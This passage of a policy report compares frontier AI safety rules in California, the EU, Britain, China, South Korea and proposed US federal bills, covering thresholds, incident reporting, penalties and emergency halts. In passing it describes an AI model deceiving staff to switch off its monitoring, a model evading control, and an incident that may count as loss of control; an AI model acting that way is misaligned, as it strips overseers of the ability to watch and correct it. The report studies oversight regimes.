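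California can correct such errors, but slowly. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the legislature can make the change. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list which companies to cover among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

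### What California gave up to pass SB 53

SB 53 reflects two rounds of concessions. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created new liability for harm, required developers to build a way to shut their models down, and made cloud providers check who their customers were, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Senator Wiener left those provisions out of SB 53, and opponents then won further changes to the bill.

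According to the Assembly committee, legislators removed the California bill's requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly had added the $100 million threshold only that summer to spare smaller startups. Legislators also made risk assessments of internal use confidential, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm.

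*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee confirms that the amendments responded to opposition. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and other business groups wanted more changes. Anthropic supported it.

Supporters of the compromise can point out that the stronger bill never became law. The Carnegie Endowment sees an advantage in flexible requirements that companies can fill in as they work out best practices. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 with the audits left in, but Illinois's governor signed a law with audits less than a year later, so they were politically possible in at least one state.

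For a company with $600 million in annual revenue, California's $1 million penalty cap is about 0.17% of revenue, down from 1.7% under the original $10 million cap, although penalties for several violations could add up. New York and Illinois tripled the cap for repeat violations. Illinois also restored the audits for any large developer its law covers, starting two years earlier than California had planned. The narrower definition of an incident has done more lasting damage, because New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, places bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in the same emerging consensus. If more states copy California's list of incidents unchanged, developers in those states won't have to report a stolen model that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

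## The European Union's duties and the approaches of other countries

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a frontier model for its own tests and have it taken off the market, powers that no American state has. Developers send most of the required documents to the Commission's AI Office, where the public can't read them, whereas the three state laws rely mainly on publication.

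### Which models the Act covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, because of either the model's reach or likely harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it could cover a million small frauds, which California's single-incident rule leaves out.

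The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes systemic risk and adds safety duties. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as how many businesses use it.

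The European Union's duties have no revenue threshold. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales would escape most of the American duties, but it must meet all of the European ones once it puts a model on the market there. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls just below the American compute threshold but is at nine times the European one.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that they will. A company that plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to give notice before training starts.

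The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer places a model on the market even if it only builds the model into its own chatbot and doesn't sell access to it, so the rules still apply. The exception for purely internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act may therefore cover some models that never leave the company, though apparently only if the company has put a system built on the model into service.

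The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Customers may have stopped using many of these older models by the 2027 deadline.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 imposes four duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", and the evaluation must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

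The EU's duties go further than the state laws, which mainly require a developer to explain its approach to risk and follow it. Under the EU rules, a developer has to test for risk and reduce it even if it never promised to. Because testing must reflect the state of the art, a test that is acceptable now can also become unacceptable later. For example, a developer couldn't rely for long on virology questions that models already answer better than most experts.

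Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a company must run or what score counts as passing. Developers can follow an approved code of practice for more detailed guidance. Those that follow neither a code nor a recognised European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

### The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*. The Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk.

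A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. In the framework, the company must set risk tiers based on what a model can do and explain when it would consider a risk acceptable. It must allow a safety margin for the limits of its tests, similar to m in the earlier calculation, U + m < T. It must also estimate when its models will reach a higher tier and run lighter tests at set points during each model's life. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model until further protections have reduced the risk.

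The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. This requirement probably explains why OpenAI covers manipulation in the document it wrote for its legal duties but no longer in its Preparedness Framework. Companies still choose their own risk tiers and safety margins, as they do in California, but in Europe a regulator reads their full reasoning and can challenge it.

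By the time a signatory places a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains why the company decided to release the model, describes the tests and protections, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling prevents the company from choosing the most flattering results. The company generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

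A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late. If it released a model on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 March. Even a report sent on time would reach the AI Office only at release, so the office can't use the evidence to decide whether to allow the release.

The Code requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. A company can skip the independent testing under either of two conditions.

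One exemption applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has been through the process or was on sale before the Code. The company must not foresee materially different ways for the new model to cause harm, and must know of no difference between the models that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A new flagship will usually fail this test because it is better at most things, so the exemption mainly helps smaller or cheaper models. But companies have some room for judgement in choosing the benchmarks, and a benchmark that both models have mastered can't show which is more dangerous.

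The other condition is that the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. The company then has to treat the lack of outside testing as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption could matter in practice because few organisations can do this testing.

**Incident reports.** Deadlines under the Code start when the company learns that its model was involved.

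| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

European and American rules require early warning of different incidents. Suppose the $600 million company discovers on 1 March 2027 that thieves have copied its weights, and nobody has been hurt. Under the Code it must tell the AI Office by 6 March, but none of the three American states would require a report. If its model had instead deceived staff in order to switch off its monitoring, without harming anyone, all three states would require a report, but the event would not fit any of the European categories well.

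### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with Article 55 because the Act's duties are mandatory. The benefit of signing is predictability, since the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign GPAI Code of Practice*.

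For the first year, the AI Office could talk to companies but not penalize them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

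According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and the company discuss how to improve the company's practices. It reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks aren't enough. This makes sense while the methods are still immature, but outsiders can't tell whether a private dialogue has changed anything.

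On 26 August, Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models, and came after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Borak described them as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, which gives companies a strong reason to answer carefully, although answering doesn't make a model safer.

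The AI Office must still be able to judge the answers. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it and held its first meeting only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and has sought contractors to help evaluate AI agents.

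### Confidential reports or public ones

Under the European approach, a developer can give the regulator evidence that it couldn't safely publish, such as details of a biological test or the weak points of a filter. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in this evidence. In California, the developer may redact the same details from its published framework and transparency report, and the state doesn't routinely receive the full versions. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a developer can redact from a public document.

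The disadvantage is that the public has to trust the regulator. If the AI Office misread a report or gave in to political pressure, nobody outside could point it out. Publication lets academics, journalists and rival companies examine the reports, and some of them will notice things that officials miss. The Code does require signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive material.

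The two approaches overlap somewhat. Californian officials receive confidential summaries of internal-use risk, and large companies that sell on both continents have to produce both sets of documents. The AI Office also offers employees a secure channel for reporting violations, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its developer. These channels give the office information that developers might leave out of their own reports. Confidential reporting probably gives better evidence to fewer people, so its value depends heavily on how many skilled staff the regulator has and whether it is willing to use its powers.

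### Britain's ten gaps

Britain's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only with the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this arrangement has come under threat. Britain has no frontier AI law, and its regulators can't prevent a model's release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

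In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The table pairs each gap with the closest EU or US state rule.

| Gap in British rules | Nearest rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | American states define catastrophic risk; in the EU, developers set the tiers |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | The Commission can demand access |
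| No independent check of safety claims | Outside tests under the EU Code, with exemptions; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Internal-use summaries in three states; EU risk assessment during development |
| No duty to prove safety before release | The EU Model Report, due at release |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Duties in the EU and three states |
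| No power to halt unsafe development or release | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | The EU Code asks signatories to allow for the way they release a model |
| Unclear liability and redress | New EU product liability rules cover software from 9 December 2026 |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protections in California and Illinois; the AI Office's reporting channel |

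The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a statutory regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents. The committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, so it wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, using evidence from the institute.

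A power to prohibit release would go further than the European rules, which let the Commission act on a model once it is on the market. Ministers would also have to state a threshold, which neither the EU nor any American state has done.

The main practical difficulty is jurisdiction. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could bar a model from its own market, as the EU can, but its market is smaller, so a company might release there later or not at all. A ban would also do little to keep out a model whose weights people can download.

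The government has so far focused on diplomacy. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always stay in control of AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His four "guardrails" include openness from developers and checks by independent experts. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's evaluations, so access remains voluntary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

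### China's security assessment and filing

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Its rules, in force since August 2023, require companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had listed 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. The rules don't cover research or a company's internal use.

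A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, sets out what the assessment involves, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on it. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that threatens state power or national unity, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial secrecy. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless questions, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

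These are passing scores, which Western laws lack, but they mostly measure whether the model produces forbidden content, not how well it can break into a network or guide someone through making a pathogen. A 90% pass mark would also be far too low for testing those abilities. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being unacceptable, someone who asked five times would have a 41% chance of getting at least one such answer.

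The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, also discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is guidance, not a condition of filing. China's experience shows that a state can review hundreds of AI services before launch, but a review for dangerous capabilities would need different tests and rarer expertise.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

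South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It combines support for the industry with duties on developers, and its safety provisions resemble the European approach more than the Californian one. Operators of AI systems above a training-compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the systems' lives, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and adds conditions about the system's technology and likely effects on people.

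The act's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. For a large foreign developer, the fine matters much less than the risk of damaging its relationship with the government of an important market. The act doesn't give the ministry the power to approve or reject each release.

### The Paris declaration

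On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the French presidency, it is the first to combine commitments from AI companies in an international response to the risks of the most advanced models.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. Signatories also agreed to work on a common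 evaluation framework and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. If the repository is built, it would make models easier to compare and make public some evidence that European law lets companies keep confidential.

Six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

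BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and xAI isn't on the published list of signatories either. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, as did the leaders of Britain and Japan. Neither Britain nor Japan appears on most lists of signatories, but Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first to endorse the declaration. dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* found no official EU representative on the list of participants, although the EU has the most detailed binding rules on the subject.

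Like the Seoul commitments of 2024, the declaration is not legally binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work unless regulators followed it up. Most of the promises require little new from OpenAI and Anthropic, which already publish system cards and admit outside evaluators. The declaration would change more at companies that do less testing, and several of the largest developers haven't signed it.

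Binding international rules look unlikely while the United States opposes them. In September, Canada, Finland, Norway and 17 other countries called for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that on the same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

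## Federal proposals in the United States and the power to block a release

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but members of both parties have written bills that would let the federal government block a model's release. The state laws punish developers for hiding a danger or breaking their own promises. Under these bills, the government could also block a release by a developer that had disclosed everything and kept every promise. The main federal bills would not create an approval system, because companies could release a model unless the government stepped in.

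### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two of its models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes this to restrictions under American export controls, which limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the restriction applied to foreign users, but Anthropic shut out everyone to avoid breaking it. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

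A rule about foreigners therefore worked as a general ban for 19 days. Export controls are an awkward tool for AI safety because they depend on who receives a technology and don't address whether a model is too dangerous for Americans to use. The American Action Forum sees the episode as showing how much uncertainty governments and developers face without a clear statute.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

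The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed attempt at such a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The bill divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
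| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report by release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration, summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

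The spending test covers laboratories that have raised billions but sell little, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold misses. It doesn't cover a laboratory with no product, because a company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests. The company from the earlier examples would be in the middle tier after three years at $600 million in revenue if it had also spent $1 billion on AI. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defends the tiers as a way to focus on a handful of companies and spare startups.

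Many of the duties copy state law, but the bill tightens several. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Companies that redact a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. Companies would also have to report stolen weights or loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face might have counted as a loss of control, since the bill's exception for tests applies only to deception. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so publishing a framework a month late could cost $30 million.

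The bill's rules on false statements are weaker than those in the state laws. Its general ban covers only statements in a company's transparency reports that the company knows are inaccurate. Large companies also face fines for false information in their registration, and very large ones for material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports they must file after each verifier's assessment. California's rule seems to cover interviews and careless claims as well.

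### Verifiers for the largest companies

The yearly auditor checks whether a large company followed its own framework. The verification organisation, which only very large companies must hire, judges whether the framework and the company's protections are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

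Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $20 billion and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, which makes it $30 billion. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the result would mostly reflect the verifier's judgement. The standard also compares only total benefits with total harm, although the company and its customers would enjoy most of the benefits and strangers might suffer the harm. Even so, the standard is closer to a pass mark than anything in the state laws.

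Verifiers would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response is enough. The bill doesn't require the company to adopt the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules might. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be badly protected. It would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct. This immunity may draw firms into a tiny market, but it also gives them less reason to be thorough.

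The largest companies would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one was licensed, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the Under Secretary issued the first licence on 1 December, the companies would have until December 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not come until June 2029, more than two years after the bill became law.

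### Stopping a model by emergency order

A verifier can't block a release, but if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and can also act without a referral. The risk must be "present or impending" and meet the same threshold as in the state laws, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Because the power covers internal use, it could apply to a prototype that the company never meant to release.

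Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2028. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires by 15 April. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

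No court can review the provisional order until a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales before any judge looked at the evidence. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully defy one could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

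This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June suspension, since the government could have given a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals.

### Anthropic's draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal district judge in Washington to halt a model under the draft, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Outside evaluators would register with the department and assess the companies periodically. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

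Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to block a release. The bill would also require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
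|---|---|---|---|
| What allows a halt | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of the same size, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades control | A reported incident |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Who must warn the government, and when | The verifier, within 72 hours of its conclusion | The evaluator, within 72 hours of finishing its assessment | The company, within 15 days |

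As worded in the bottom row, Anthropic's draft would apparently let an evaluator who noticed an imminent danger halfway through a two-month assessment wait until the end to report it. Its list of dangers is also shorter than the FRONTIER Act's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. These differences support Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House bill.

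The draft also looks more cautious than what Anthropic proposed in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the June framework as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under the October draft, as the press has described it, the department would also have to convince a judge that the risk is imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill represents the June proposals, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's framework, included an outside evaluator with no power to block a release.

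The Kill Switch Act has larger penalties than the other proposals, at $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counts as a new system, the act would not cover any model on the day of its release.

### The White House accord

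The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

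The accord could still speed up outside auditing, because the companies promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, before Illinois requires them to. But the accord gives the government no power to punish a company that hires a lenient auditor or ignores a critical one.

### Should a release need approval?

Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for mandatory government review. Dario Amodei's comparison of frontier models with aircraft implies something similar.

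Supporters point to harm that nobody can undo, such as an outbreak from an engineered pathogen or the publication of dangerous weights. An emergency order can prevent such harm only if officials learn of the danger in time. The FRONTIER Act requires a company's transparency report only by the day of release, so the Secretary might have little warning about a new model from a company too small to need a verifier.

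Companies also have weak incentives to wait. A developer collects all the revenue from an early release but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and its rivals may not wait. Opponents of a power to block releases can point out that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without any law requiring it to, though that decision also suited its business.

**Delay.** Approval costs time even when a model is safe. Let p be the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe, H the size of the harm, and q the chance that a review would catch the danger. If each day of waiting costs D and the review takes T days, it is worth doing when:

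q × p × H > D × T

Suppose a 30-day review costs $10 million a day in lost benefits, or $300 million in total. To justify the review, q × p would have to exceed 30% for a $1 billion catastrophe, the smallest that the bills cover, but only 0.3% for a $100 billion one. Requiring approval therefore makes sense mainly for the largest risks, and only if the reviewers are good at spotting them. The formula also leaves out the harm from wrongly blocking safe models and from making security staff wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in their own systems. A fixed deadline would limit the losses from delay, but also what the reviewers could test.

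**Incumbents.** Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the June proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Such rules could favor incumbents, since a review costs about as much for a small company as for a big one and qualified reviewers are scarce. Spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would exempt most newcomers, but a challenger would cross the threshold just as it began to compete with the leaders.

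Officials who can block a release can also use that power to reward friends and punish critics. CNA notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export restrictions. It doesn't say the ban led to the restrictions, but a company with that history has good reason to want a judge involved. The FRONTIER Act relies on written reasons, expiry dates and notice to Congress within three days, and involves a judge only later. Anthropic's draft brings in the judge first, which protects companies better but could delay action in an emergency. The delay may be short, because federal courts can rule on urgent requests within hours or days, though a judge would still rely on technical evidence from the Commerce Department.

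AI testers have no agreed, detailed standards like those aircraft inspectors apply. METR, for example, got three very different time horizons for one model from the same runs. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that most of what OpenAI's proposal needs to work doesn't exist yet, including threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessments. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its June framework that it was more confident about some parts than others.

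Supporters can answer that the developer should carry the burden of proof, perhaps with a safety case, so the government doesn't need a perfect test. This only partly meets the objection, because if neither side can measure the danger, officials must either refuse nearly every powerful model or approve whichever company writes the best document. The objection is strong against a general licence for all frontier models, but weaker against a review of irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that has already reached a high capability threshold, because wrongly approving such a step is much worse than approving it late.

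### Which state laws would survive

These arguments also bear on who should make the rules. The technology industry has sought federal preemption for AI rules of all kinds, meaning that federal law would override state law, but Congress has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate those laws.

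The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft's three-year preemption would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

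The version introduced in July is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. A company's opponents could argue that the word "new" leaves existing laws in force, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State protections for whistleblowers seem to fall outside these areas. In return, state attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue companies under the federal act.

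On 19 November Trahan published a new outline with "floor" preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. Under the July wording, federal law would also be the maximum in those three areas. Ten days after the outline came out, Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not appeared.

A federal floor raises the question of who decides which law is stricter, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists among the open issues. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, but its rule on false statements is stronger. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, California would keep its rule on false statements and lose its deadline. If they compared whole statutes, one law would displace the other entirely.

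Industry groups want one set of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said that differing state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, but this figure depends on the association's own assumptions and concerns AI laws in general. The case for a single set of rules is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state laws share a template and none of them applies its heavier duties to small businesses.

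### After the midterm elections

The 3 November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package, Saxena (2026) reported in September in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, still wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the deadline. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, with a federal floor.

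A Democratic majority makes a floor more likely but can't enact one alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, 31 more votes than Democrats have in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Republicans may want preemption in exchange for their votes, and weaker preemption would give Democrats less to offer. Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks.

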